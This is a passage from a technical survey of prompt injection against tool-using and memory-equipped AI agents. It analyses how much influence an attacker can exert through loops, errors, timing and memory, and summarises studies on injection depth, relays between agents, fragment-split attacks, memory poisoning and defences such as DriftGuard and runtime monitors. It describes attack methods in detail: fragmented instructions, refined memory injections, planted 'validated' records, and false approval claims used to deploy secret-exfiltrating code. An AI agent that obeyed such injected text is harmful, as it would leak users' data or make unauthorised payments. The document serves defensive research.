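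The number of simulated runs doubles with each bit. At one second per run, 10 bits take 17 minutes, 20 bits take 12 days and 30 bits take 34 years. Sequences that begin with the same answers can share their first steps. If one model call follows each answer, this reduces the calls needed for ten questions from 10,240 to 2,046. Even so, the method is practical only up to about 20 bits, so it can't cover the 300 bits of the earlier example.

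Opaque variables need separate treatment. If the agent pays whatever account number the invoice contains, the simulation shows a payment to an unknown account, which the attacker may have chosen. The check can pass such a run only if some other rule restricts the account number, for example by allowing payments only to accounts the user has saved.

Determinism is the most demanding condition. The trusted inputs, including the calendar, the contact list and the results of other tools, have to stay the same between the check and the real run. A privileged model that samples its replies can act differently in the real run than it did in the simulation. Repeating the simulation helps little with rare harms. To be 95% confident that one sequence leads to the payment in fewer than one in a million runs, the program would need about three million simulated runs without a payment, repeated for each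 of the 1,024 sequences.

Random replies also create a subtler problem. Suppose the privileged model picks a reference word at random, includes it in its question, and pays if the answer matches a rule that depends on the word. Each fixed sequence of answers might lead to payment only half the time, but an injection in the email can tell the quarantined model to give the matching answer every time, because that model also reads the question. Fixing all random choices before the run avoids this, provided the check and the real run use the same choices.

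### Outcomes that the count misses

Both the bit count and the check depend on listing everything that can differ after the agent reads untrusted text. Several differences are easy to leave out.

**Loops.** If an agent asks one yes-or-no question per attachment, the attacker controls the number of questions by choosing how many files to attach. Allowing up to ten attachments gives 2,047 possible sequences of answers, compared with 1,024 for exactly ten. Without a maximum, the number of sequences is unbounded. In Jacob and colleagues' scheduling and bug-fixing agents, the quarantined model similarly determines how many time slots or code regions to return, and only the cap on array length keeps the number of possible outputs finite. A program can remove the extra outcomes by always running the loop ten times and filling in "no" for missing files.

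**Retries.** Suppose the program retries up to three times when an answer is malformed. If the number of attempts is visible to the privileged model, a yes-or-no question has nine possible outcomes (either answer after one to four attempts, or complete failure), which is 3.2 bits instead of 1. AgentSys limits retries for each tool result, which keeps the number of outcomes finite, unlike the untracked retry loop around CaMeL.

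**Errors.** A yes/no question that can also return "error" has three outcomes, so ten questions have 59,049 possible sequences if the agent continues after each error. Ending the run at the first error reduces this to 2,047, but lets an attacker stop the assistant's work at will. Free-text error messages are much worse, because a parser that quotes the text it couldn't read can copy an injection to the privileged model. AgentSys avoids this by returning errors from a fixed set.

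A limit on what a call may return must also count refusals. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the agent may fetch only web addresses on a permitted list. An injected instruction tells it to fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and the attacker's forbidden page otherwise. Anyone who can see whether the program refused the request learns the bit. Refusals can also let an attacker influence the agent. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the program told the planner when it had blocked a call, so that the planner could try something else. Untrusted text that provokes a refusal can therefore change the next step.

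SPA never returns errors to the planner for a second attempt, but it saves results only after a request succeeds. An attacker whose email makes the quarantined model return an invalid value can stop the agent from saving anything, so the next day's planner will find no stored result. Whether a result is stored gives the attacker up to 1 bit of influence on the planner, even though the planner never sees untrusted text.

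**Timing.** An email can make a quarantined model think for longer before it answers "yes" or "no". If the privileged model sees a timestamp accurate to the second and the delay can be anything up to a minute, the delay adds almost 6 bits to the answer. The order of answers can carry far more. If 100 quarantined calls run in parallel and the program lists their answers as they arrive, there are $100!$ possible orders, or about 525 bits. Listing the answers in a fixed order removes those bits. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover timing.

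An attacker could use 100 three-bit answers, or 300 bits, to encode a 42-character instruction in standard 7-bit ASCII. The privileged model would have to decode and obey it, and none of Jacob and colleagues' attacks tried this. But capping the array's length in each return doesn't rule it out, because 100 short returns in the same context can hold as much as one long array.

The program often decodes the returned value itself. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent replaces each returned file number with the file's path, which is safe only if the attacker can't add a file whose name contains an instruction. Similarly, an inbox assistant might receive the integer 7, identifying an email, and then load that email's subject line into the privileged model's context. Although the integer carries only a few bits, the subject line exposes the model to whatever the attacker wrote there.

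Opaque variables can have the same result later. The scheduling agent copies a meeting description from the other person's emails into the user's calendar without showing it to the privileged model. If an assistant without this protection reads the calendar the next morning, the attacker's full text enters its context.

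## How injected text acts over the steps of one run: measurements

The composition rules give upper limits on an attacker's influence that hold even for texts not yet devised, but an actual attack may do much less. Several studies from 2026 ran injections against multi-step agents or built records of such attacks. We can compare their results with assumptions a designer might make about accumulation, such as that every extra call adds risk, or that individually harmless documents are harmless together.

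### When the text arrives

In wiring B of the inbox example, an email that arrives before the first call has 100 exposures, and one that arrives before the 91st has 10. If exposures add up, injected text that arrives earlier should succeed more often.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the position of the text. ReAct agents alternate between writing out their reasoning and calling tools. Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks, each with an expected sequence of three tools, and put an injection in the result of one tool per run. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool that can act. GPT-4o-mini gave these results, with 20 runs for each position:

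| Tool whose result held the injection | Runs that reached it | Successful attacks | Success among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Rashidi concludes that depth matters more than any other factor in the tests, but most of the drop occurred because the agent often didn't see the later text. It often answered the user after one tool call, and it could reach the fourth and fifth positions only by making calls the task didn't need.

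Attack success also fell among the runs that did reach the text. Rashidi suggests that the earlier harmless results had by then committed the agent to the user's task. But seven runs at each of the later positions are too few to rule out chance, and the tasks in which the agent got that far may differ from the rest. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called the poisoned tool first, so the text didn't arrive late.

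Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 100 attacks in the same tests. In 9 of the 20 runs with the injection in the first tool's result, it called no tools, so some of its resistance came from not doing the task.

Rashidi also tried limits of 3, 5 and 7 turns on GPT-4o-mini. Injections in the first tool's result succeeded in 60%, 60% and 65% of runs, and the rates for the second and third positions didn't change. (A summary chart in the paper gives 10% for a limit of 3, but the results table and the text give 60%.) This is weak evidence against the sum rule, which counts the calls that read the text. A higher limit permitted more calls, but the agent usually finished within three. These runs therefore don't test the rule on an agent that makes many calls, such as an inbox assistant that makes 100.

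Of the 18 successful injections, 12 were in the first tool's result. Rashidi therefore proposes cleaning only that result, which would remove 67% of the successes with a fixed overhead. Rashidi calculated the 67% from separate runs in which the injection appeared equally often at each position, and didn't run an agent with this defence. An attacker who knew about the defence would use a later position. Rashidi points out that injections in the second tool's result worked on three of the four file-reading tasks.

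### How long the effect lasts

An injection may change one later action or all of them. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 agent trajectories for training and testing programs that find the affected steps. Each of the 71,024 steps is labeled benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. The 5,536 successful attacks average 2.23 hijacked steps each.

That average is not evidence of how real agents behave, because Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote every trajectory, including the tool results, under rules that fixed the pattern of labels. In "full hijacks", every step after the injection serves the attacker. In "partial hijacks", the agent recovers after one or two bad steps, and in "delayed executions", it takes a single bad step between normal ones. No trajectory has more than one injection, so the collection has no data on how several would combine.

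Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on six surface features, including the number of steps, the presence of outside addresses and the number of suspicious words. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks, 23.1% of delayed executions and 8.2% of partial hijacks, and it wrongly flagged 10.5% of benign trajectories. This suggests that a monitor should not judge an attack by how much of the run it disturbs, since one bad step is enough to make a payment. Looking up which fictional user and contacts appear in a trajectory identifies attacks with 86.1% accuracy, so a high score from a more complex detector would also need careful checking.

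*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) measured how many steps live agents took to act on an injection after reading it. GPT-4o-mini typically took the harmful action one step later, and never more than two steps later. DeepSeek usually acted within two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the user's task first and carried out the injection up to 12 steps after reading it. An agent that has gone several steps without acting on an injection may therefore still act on it.

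Wang also measured how much the wording of each step differed from the user's task. In one scenario, GPT-4o-mini's attacked runs scored 0.571 and 0.747 at the first two steps, close to the 0.563 and 0.714 of clean runs. The difference became large only at the third step, the harmful action, so the influence didn't build up gradually, at least in the agent's wording.

### Relays between agents

When one agent reads a web page and writes a note for a second agent, a designer might hope that some of the attacker's influence disappears at each handover, as contraction over a cascade would predict. Wang tested this by including a unique random code in each injection and logging where the code reappeared. The study made 950 runs with five models. In its two-agent web test, both agents used the same model:

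| Model | Runs | Code in the first agent's note | Code in the second agent's harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All of the loss happened when the first agent wrote its note. Every code that got into a note also reached the harmful action, so these results don't fit a steady rate of fading per relay. The zeros for the two Claude models are encouraging, but zero in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Wang also used undisguised injections, while the contraction factor depends on the worst text an attacker could write.

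The code is an imperfect sign of whether the instruction survived, because a note can contain a reworded instruction without the code, or the code with a weakened instruction. In a smaller test with PDF files, the second agent was GPT-4o-mini, and it always received the code. It took the harmful action in all three runs where DeepSeek had written the note, but in none of the three where another GPT-4o-mini had. Wang tentatively attributes this to DeepSeek copying instructions word for word and GPT-4o-mini paraphrasing them.

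When Claude Haiku wrote the note, it kept the code out in all three runs, but when it read GPT-4o-mini's notes, it took the harmful action in two of three. Three runs per pairing are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, a designer can't measure each model alone and multiply the survival rates, because the reader's rate depends on which model wrote the note. The composition rules avoid this problem by taking the worst case over all possible notes.

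In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, Sidot (2026) studied a longer chain of five agents that turn an outside request for a software feature into running code. One sorts requests, one writes the code, and a scanner, a reviewer and an approver check it. The agents used five models from three companies. In 280 runs, the request described a harmless-sounding feature whose code would send the system's secrets to an attacker.

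The chain deployed the harmful code in 2 of 40 runs, and in 4 of 40 when the request also falsely claimed that the company's security process had already approved it. Without the scanner, requests with the false claim succeeded in 35% of runs when each checker's instructions described that checker as the only control, and in 55% when the instructions mentioned the others.

The checks did not act independently, because the scanner changed what the other agents did as well as blocking code. It blocked only about 20% of the code that came with the false claim. Blocking alone would have lowered the 35–55% to 28–44%, but the actual figure was 10%. Sidot notes that the agent writing the code tended to remove the secrets after the scanner flagged the code.

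Shared text can also make checks fail together. The same false approval reached every checker, and checkers cited it when they let the code through. Adding another checker that reads the same claim may therefore help less than you would expect from its own success rate. Sidot recommends a control based on where a request came from, but the experiment didn't include one. Sidot works for Senthex, a security company whose firewall recorded the runs.

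### Repeated exposures

Suppose each exposure has a probability $p$ of causing the harmful action, independently of the others. All $k$ exposures fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In the inbox example, if each call is limited to 0.01 bits of min-capacity, the email can raise the probability of payment by at most 0.7 percentage points per call. If each exposure independently had a 0.7% chance of causing the payment, the total chance would be 0.7% in wiring A and about 50% over the 100 exposures in wiring B.

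The total in wiring B changes if the outcomes are correlated. It stays at 0.7% if the email works either on every call in a run or on none, and reaches 70% if no run has more than one success. The per-call probability is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine the total. Exposures in one run share the same email, model and growing context, so their outcomes may be correlated.

Wang's results show that the formula can fail badly. DeepSeek obeyed the injections in 17 of 68 runs, or 25%. At that rate, at least one of 24 independent attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time, but all 24 attempts that used stored notes failed. All 16 attempts that used poisoned web pages or other tool results in the two simpler scenarios succeeded, so the 25% is an average over very different cases. Wang also ran the models at temperature zero, where they nearly always choose the most probable token,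 so repeating an attack mostly repeats its result.

Rashidi's data seem to fit the formula much better. At least one of the positions worked on 15 of the 20 tasks, or 75%. From the success rates of 60%, 20% and 10% at the first three positions, the formula predicts

$$1-0.4\times0.8\times0.9\approx71\%.$$

The difference is less than one task. This doesn't show that exposures are independent, because no run contained more than one injection. A task that ends after one tool call can fail only at the first position, so the attack successes at different positions come partly from different kinds of task.

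$p$ also depends on the injected text. When Rashidi changed only the style of the injection at the first position, GPT-4o-mini obeyed between 5 and 15 times out of 20, depending on the style. An attacker with several attempts would vary the wording instead of resending the same email.

### Fragments that work together

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) automated such attempts. Their attack splits an instruction into two incomplete fragments, spreads them through a long document, and adds a cue that tells the agent to combine related pieces. A search program runs the agent, checks how far the attack got, and revises the wording. The researchers tested seven models on 81 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in simulated email, GitHub and Slack accounts.

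With 8,000 tokens of filler text around the fragments, the search succeeded on 61.4% of the combinations. The rate ranged from 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 91.4% for Gemma 4 31B. When the same search kept the instruction whole, with no filler, it succeeded on 32.8%.

A fixed fragment attack, with no search, succeeded 5.1% of the time. At that rate, 60 independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 96% of cases. Each search could make up to 129 attempts and use failed attempts to guide later ones, yet the searches succeeded in far fewer than 96% of cases. Some combinations evidently resisted almost every variation, so the failures of attempts against them were correlated.

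For the fragments of a single attack, the formula errs in the other direction and predicts too few successes. Lee and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on four of the models and removed parts of them. The cue alone never worked, and the cue with one fragment worked between 0% and 29.3% of the time, depending on the model, the environment and the fragment. For Gemma on GitHub, the two fragments had separate success rates of 13.0% and 27.5%, from which the formula predicts 37% for both together. The full attack had succeeded in every case, but this overstates its usual success rate because Lee and colleagues tested only cases where it had succeeded. Even so, for GPT-5.1 on Slack, neither fragment worked without the other, so the formula predicts that the full attack would never succeed.

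The agent can also combine fragments of an attack from separate tool results. When the fragments were split this way, with 16,000 tokens of filler and some extra prompting, attacks succeeded on 47.6% of combinations. None succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, while 96.3% succeeded against Ministral 3 14B.

Any program that checks documents one at a time can therefore miss an attack split across several. Suppose an inbox assistant tests each email among ordinary mail and admits every email that doesn't change its behavior. Both fragments could pass this test and then together cause a payment. The XOR example has the same structure.

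Per-document bounds add up if each one holds whatever else is in the context, including the attacker's other documents. The proof of group privacy replaces one hostile document at a time, so when an attack is split into two fragments, one comparison removes a fragment while the other is still in the context. If the pair succeeds, that comparison would show a large effect. A check therefore has to cover contexts that contain the attacker's other documents, or the program has to keep the documents apart. For example, if a separate quarantined call reads each email and returns only "yes" or "no", the full fragments never share a context. Lee and colleagues left tests against stronger defences to later work.

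### Reconstructing influence from logs

To find which text caused a suspicious payment, NeuroTaint, the auditing program by Cai and colleagues, first searches the log for copied or reworded text. If it finds none, it asks a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the payment without the suspect text.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text was meant to reach or change a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 scenarios and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, given the same list of untrusted sources and sensitive actions, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. In 40 scenarios, the text changed the agent's decision without leaving recognisable content in the action. NeuroTaint found 37 of these and FIDES found 17.

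These results suggest that an investigator can often trace influence over many steps without access to the model's internals. But the correct answers came from the design of each scenario, not from rerunning the agent many times without the injected text. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models may stop an attack before it reaches the action, so the lower recall reflects both the agent's resistance and NeuroTaint's mistakes.

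NeuroTaint also removes only one source at a time. This works for most fragments, because removing either one usually stops the action, but it can fail for duplicates. If two emails contain the same instruction, removing one would still leave the other to trigger the payment, so each email appears to have had no influence. To catch this, the program would have to remove sources in groups, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added source.

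### From success rates to bits and epsilon

These studies counted successes over whole runs, followed a copied code, or compared labels. None measured influence in bits or epsilon per call. NeuroTaint gives each of its judgments about a missing source a confidence score between 0 and 1, but the judging model generates this score itself, and Cai and colleagues warn that it is not a calibrated probability.

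Converting the counts into budgets doesn't work well either. Rashidi's 60% is a share of 20 different tasks, each run once at temperature zero. It doesn't mean that any one task had a 60% chance of failing. The injection may have made the harmful action almost certain on 12 tasks and had no effect on the other eight.

Even if we treat the 60% as a probability, we can infer little about epsilon from it. Rashidi's 95% confidence intervals put the attacked rate above 38.7% and the baseline rate, which was zero in 20 runs, below 16.1%. The injection therefore made the action at least 2.4 times as likely, so epsilon for the whole run was at least 0.9. If the true baseline was one in a million, epsilon was at least 12.9. Twenty baseline runs are too few to tell these cases apart, and neither figure shows how much any single call contributed.

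To measure one call's epsilon, a tester would need to compute a probability ratio like Kim and colleagues' score for many texts and many histories, including histories that contain the attacker's other documents. Even then, the largest ratio found would give only a lower limit on epsilon.

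## How injected text persists through agent memory: measurements

An injection that fails in the session where the agent first reads it can still succeed later if the agent's memory has saved it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one injection to one tool result and then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. With a memory system called Mem0, the agent obeyed the injection in 10% of the sessions where it first appeared, but in 21% of later tasks, when the injection could reach the agent only through memory.

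### How agent memory works

At the start of a session, the program searches the memory store for entries related to the user's request and puts them in the context. After the agent finishes the task, the program gives the memory system a record of the session, including the tool results. The memory system, usually using a language model, selects what to save and may rewrite or link older entries. An injection in a tool result can therefore enter the store even if the agent ignored it.

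Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems:

| System | What it saves | What a later session receives |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note on each session, linked to related notes, which it may revise | Up to 5 notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | The session's text and a graph of the people, things and relations in it | 10 facts from the graph, without the session's text |
| Letta | The conversation, an archive and a small core memory | The whole core memory, plus up to 5 results from each search |
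| Mem0 | Facts that a language model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Extracted facts, linked to the sessions they came from | The best-matching facts and the sessions linked to them |

Four of the systems saved some form of the injection at least 97% of the time. Mem0 saved it only 61% of the time, possibly because its fact extraction left it out. Retrieval matters as much as storage. In one run, Graphiti stored the injection word for word but left it out of the facts it returned. In Memora, retrieving a harmless fact can bring back an injection because the fact links to the session that contained the injection.

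### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways an injection can come back in a later session. In *persistence*, the agent retrieves an entry from the session where the injection arrived. In *propagation*, it retrieves a poisoned entry that the memory system wrote or rewrote after that session. The program leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves, so an injection can spread only through the agent's own words and actions or through the memory system's revisions of older entries.

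The main tests used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, built from AgentDojo tasks. The attacker's goals included transferring \$10 to a given account. Yang and colleagues also gave a language model a description of the memory system and had it refine each injection on separate practice tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna before and after refinement.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Share of those that included a propagated entry | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded |
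|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% → 93% | 40% → 63% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | 33% → 31% | 18% → 37% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | 65% → 72% | 23% → 54% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% → 72% | 22% → 46% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | 86% → 93% | 38% → 52% | 20% → 30% |

Most sessions with a propagated entry also retrieved the original. Deleting only the original would therefore often leave a copy in the context.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries can make an instruction look like established practice. The rates of propagation and obedience rose together, but obedience could also cause propagation, because an agent that obeys an injection creates a new record of having done so.

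The refined injections also worked on other models, to very different degrees. These are the shares of later tasks in which the attack succeeded:

| Memory system | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44% | 24% | 29% | 34% |
| Graphiti | 9% | 0.3% | 3% | 2% |
| Letta | 46% | 5% | 35% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 2% | 16% | 7% |
| Memora | 30% | 49% | 39% | 32% |

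Each model ran both the agent and the memory system's language-model steps, so the table can't separate the agent's effect from the memory system's. Retrieval alone doesn't reliably predict harm. With GLM-5.3 Flash and Letta, the injection was retrieved in every later task, but the attack succeeded in only 15% of them.

In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, attack success rates fell over time for every system except Letta. More than 30 sessions after the injection, Letta's rate was still about 15%, probably because its core memory appears in every session. But when its memory already held about 48 harmless conversations, Letta retrieved the injected text in only 8% of later tasks, and no attack succeeded. Memora did worse under the same conditions, with at least one successful attack in 45% of runs. Testing with an empty memory can therefore produce the wrong ranking of systems for an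 assistant that someone has used for months.

### Planted records of success

Some agents save their successful tasks as examples to imitate. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted false successes in the memory of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o. The agent ran code from a document they gave it, and the code built a store of 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. One poisoned record contained advice to skip the checks on a data file and mark them as passed. Another contained a command that uploads a dataset to an outside address. All were tagged "validated" and "safe".

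Srivastava and He then searched the store with 12 ordinary requests. For each request, the agent received the top three results from a search for shared words and the top three from a search for similar meaning. Poisoned records made up 9% of the store but 23 of the 48 records retrieved (48%), so for a given request, each poisoned record was about nine times as likely to appear as a harmless one.

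The researchers wrote all the records and requests themselves, so the 48% may not hold for a real memory store. The attack also works only on an agent that runs code from documents, and an attacker who has found such an agent could do harm without touching its memory.

Srivastava and He claim that the agent's behaviour gradually drifts towards the unsafe practices, reasoning that an agent that keeps retrieving such records will keep imitating them. Their experiment counted retrieved records but did not measure what the agent did with them or whether its behaviour changed over time.

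One proposed defence is for the agent to cryptographically sign the records of its own successful tasks and ignore unsigned records. This would block records that an attacker plants, but not necessarily those the agent writes after copying them. If the agent imitates a poisoned record and the task appears to succeed, the agent will sign the new record itself.

### Tracing an action to a memory

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' behaviour under several memory attacks, including Srivastava and He's. That attack succeeded in 20% to 48% of tasks on three benchmarks when the agent had no defence. This confirms that planted successes can change an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the change is gradual.

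DriftGuard is meant to find which retrieved memory is responsible. To create its training data, Pan and colleagues restore an agent to the moment before an action and run it forward twice. One run uses the original memories. The other serves as a baseline for a single memory, which a language model has rewritten to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful content. Four yes-or-no labels record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation, or let a failed task succeed. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result for each label.

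They then train a small model to predict the four labels from what the agent knows before it acts. In use, DriftGuard scores each retrieved memory and rewrites those with a high score, without any reruns. The table shows DriftGuard's accuracy for GPT-5.6 Luna when DriftGuard wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Test set | Retrieved memories that were harmful | Harmful memories caught by DriftGuard | Caught by the best general-purpose model | DriftGuard's flags that were correct |
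|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6% | 67% | 53% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 73% | 56% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4% | 55% | 40% | 19% |

Most of DriftGuard's flags are false alarms because harmful memories are rare. This may be acceptable, since it rewrites flagged memories instead of discarding them. In live defence tests, it reduced the success rates of all three attacks to between 3% and 6%, and agents completed more of their tasks than without a defence. It added 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens per task, not counting the reruns for its training data. Rerunning the agent for every memory took about 20 times as long.

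Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. Propagation worsens this limitation because a session may retrieve both an injection and a copy of it. Duplicates can hide each other's effect from DriftGuard, as they can from NeuroTaint. The majority vote also hides rare effects. If a memory causes an attack in 10% of runs and rewriting it always prevents the attack, the attack label will still be negative about 97% of the time.

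### Errors in a store the agent writes itself

False entries can spread without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that saves its own answers and later reads them. The agent's memory starts with ten records about an invented company, some of which give a false figure. At each of 150 steps, the program retrieves eight records at random, asks the model for the figure, and saves the answer as a new record without deleting any old ones.

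When nine of the ten starting records were false, 173 of 220 runs with five open-weight models ended with more than half of the records false, 39 with less than a third, and only 8 in between. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, the model first saw seven false records out of eight. In one run it answered correctly anyway and then saved 148 correct answers. In the other it repeated the false figure and saved it 146 times.

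A store cleans itself by dilution, as correct answers outnumber the old errors. Suppose that a small share $f$ of the records is false and the program retrieves $k$ of them. The retrieved set contains a false record with probability of about $kf$. If the model copies it with probability $\gamma$, the new record is false with probability of about $k\gamma f$. The false share therefore grows only if

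$$k\gamma f>f,\quad\text{or}\quad \gamma>\frac1k.$$

When the agent retrieves eight records, the threshold is 12.5%. Chen and colleagues compared measured copying rates with this threshold and correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs about the capitals of real places.

The average trend predicts the outcome less well when most of the store is already false. Four of the five models copied the false figure slightly less often than its share of the store, which should have slowly reduced that share, but errors took over in most of their runs. Larger models were also affected, and errors took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

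Corrections helped most when they came early. Without corrections, errors took over in 47% of the runs in this smaller test. Adding 15 correct records at the start reduced this to 20%, but adding them at the end reduced it only to 40%. A filter that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority made memory stores that were already mostly false worse, because it rejected the corrections. Marking where records came from helped only if the mark was related to whether the records were true.

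All these results depend on random retrieval. When the program instead retrieved the records most similar to the question, it kept returning nearly the same ones. Errors then took over in 3% of runs that started with one false record in ten, compared with 53% under random retrieval. When nine in ten records were false, errors took over in every run, compared with 93% under random retrieval.

Chen and colleagues graded 87 of their own claims and listed 37 as failed, withdrawn, undecidable or otherwise limited. They had thought a run's outcome was settled early because each new record matters less as the store grows. But by their calculation, the false share could swing between extremes for the first 49 steps, and the outcome was mostly settled by the third. They also predicted that making the starting store eight times larger would shrink the spread of outcomes by a factor of 2.83, but it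 shrank by a factor of only 1.07. A near-even split between clean and false outcomes in the first 15 runs disappeared in the larger sample. With more runs, the correlation between a model's early copying rate and how often errors took over fell from 0.98 to between 0.31 and 0.80. The finding that runs end at extremes held up, but Chen and colleagues have no tested explanation for it.

### When poisoned entries multiply

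A small model can show what propagation might do over many sessions. It is an illustration, not a result from any of these studies. Suppose that each poisoned entry leads on average to $R$ new poisoned entries per session, and that the memory system deletes a share $d$ of them. If there are $P_0$ poisoned entries at the start, the expected number after $t$ sessions is

$$P_t=P_0(1+R-d)^t.$$

The number of poisoned entries grows on average when $R>d$. With $R=0.05$ and $d=0.02$, one entry becomes about 19 on average after 100 sessions. With the two values swapped, the average falls to 0.05. In a store that never deletes entries ($d=0$), any $R$ above zero produces growth.

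Growth can't continue at this rate forever, because each session retrieves and writes a limited number of entries. Even at rates that produce growth on average, an entry and all its copies can disappear by chance early on. If each entry produces at most one copy per session, the probability of this is about 39% when starting from a single entry.

The number of poisoned entries can rise while their share of memory falls. In Chen and colleagues' setting, with eight records retrieved and a copying rate of 5%, one false record among 10 would become about three among 160. The share falls from 10% to about 2%, so a random search would return a false record less often. But Srivastava and He's results suggest that an attacker can write entries that a similarity search returns far more often than a random search would.

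None of these studies measured $R$ or $d$ for attacks on a real memory system, but each offers part of an estimate:

- Yang and colleagues found propagated entries in all five systems, so $R$ was above zero in each. They counted sessions that retrieved such entries, not how many new entries each one produced.
- Srivastava and He's figures give each poisoned record a 19% chance of retrieval per request, but they did not measure what the agent saved afterwards.
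- Chen and colleagues measured how often models copy errors, in a store with no attacker and no deletion.
- Pan and colleagues measured how many harmful memories a detector catches. DriftGuard rewrites these for the current action, but a program could also delete them from the store.

Suppose a program deleted every poisoned entry that the detector caught. Each time the agent retrieves a poisoned entry, the detector catches it with probability $s$. If the detector misses it, the session produces $c$ new poisoned entries on average. The number of poisoned entries then grows when $(1-s)c>s$, however often the agent retrieves them. At DriftGuard's lowest catch rate, 55%, $c$ would have to exceed about 1.2 for the number to grow.

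That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each check is independent. If the detector misses an entry because of its wording, it will probably miss that entry again, along with any copies that keep the wording. For those entries $s$ is close to zero, so they can multiply even if $c$ is small. The detector would also delete 10% of the harmless memories it checked.

### What a session budget misses

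An attacker-influence budget that resets each session doesn't account for repeated exposures to a saved email across sessions, and it undercounts further when the email's text spreads to new memory entries. These memory systems use ordinary language models to write entries, with no proven bound on how much an attacker can influence the output, so the designer has to count every copy as new attacker text.

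Suppose the inbox assistant starts with one poisoned entry, and in every session a separate call with a budget of 0.01 bits of min-capacity reads each poisoned entry. If the entry doesn't propagate, the total reaches 1 bit after 100 sessions and no longer limits the probability of the payment. If the number of poisoned entries grows by 3% per session, the total passes 1 bit after 47 sessions and reaches about 6 bits after 100. A counter that resets every session would show only 0.19 bits even in the 100th session.

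Resetting the budget can also make the baseline wrong. If each session's baseline run starts from the current memory, the run includes any poison the program hasn't labelled, as happens when labels are missing in DP-Fusion. The correct baseline is the memory as it would be if the attacker's text had never arrived. To approximate it, the program has to record which sources contributed to each entry and keep that record across sessions, as SPA does with its trust labels.

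A lasting counter will eventually run out, so the designer also needs to limit how long untrusted entries survive. An expiry date does this only if copies keep the original's date. If every copy gets a new date, an injection that makes the agent copy it again can last past any limit.

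## Limiting actions rather than influence

Tracking an attacker's influence through calls, sessions and copied memory entries is hard, so a designer can instead limit what the agent can do. If the program removes the inbox assistant's payment tool before the assistant opens its first email, the attacker's text may change every later reply, but it can't cause a payment. The number of exposures no longer matters for this harm, so wiring A and wiring B are equally safe from it.

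### Kinds of limit

A *runtime monitor* enforces such limits. It is ordinary code between the model and the tools that allows or denies each request. It can apply several kinds of limit:

- A *call limit* caps how many times the agent may use a tool in one run.
- A *tool lock* withdraws a tool for the rest of the run.
- An *argument restriction* allows a tool only with certain inputs, such as payments to saved payees.
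- *User approval* requires a person's consent. The person may approve the next use of a tool, whatever its arguments, or one exact call.

The monitor has to be separate code because a model may ignore a warning in its prompt. In one of Alpay and Alpay's tests, two small models had another customer's secret in their context. Marking the untrusted text as data raised leaks from 3 in 16 runs to 9 in 16, while deleting the secret before the model call reduced them to zero.

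### Comparison with a reference agent

A useful assistant reveals some of the user's data on purpose, so a designer needs a way to distinguish intended disclosure from an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* does this by comparing the agent with a *reference agent*, which has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model treats untrusted text only as data and never follows instructions in it. The agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an injection lets the attacker distinguish two values of the user's data, some text sent to the reference agent would also distinguish them.

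For example, suppose a user lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting. If the agent obeys, it is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If an injection also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

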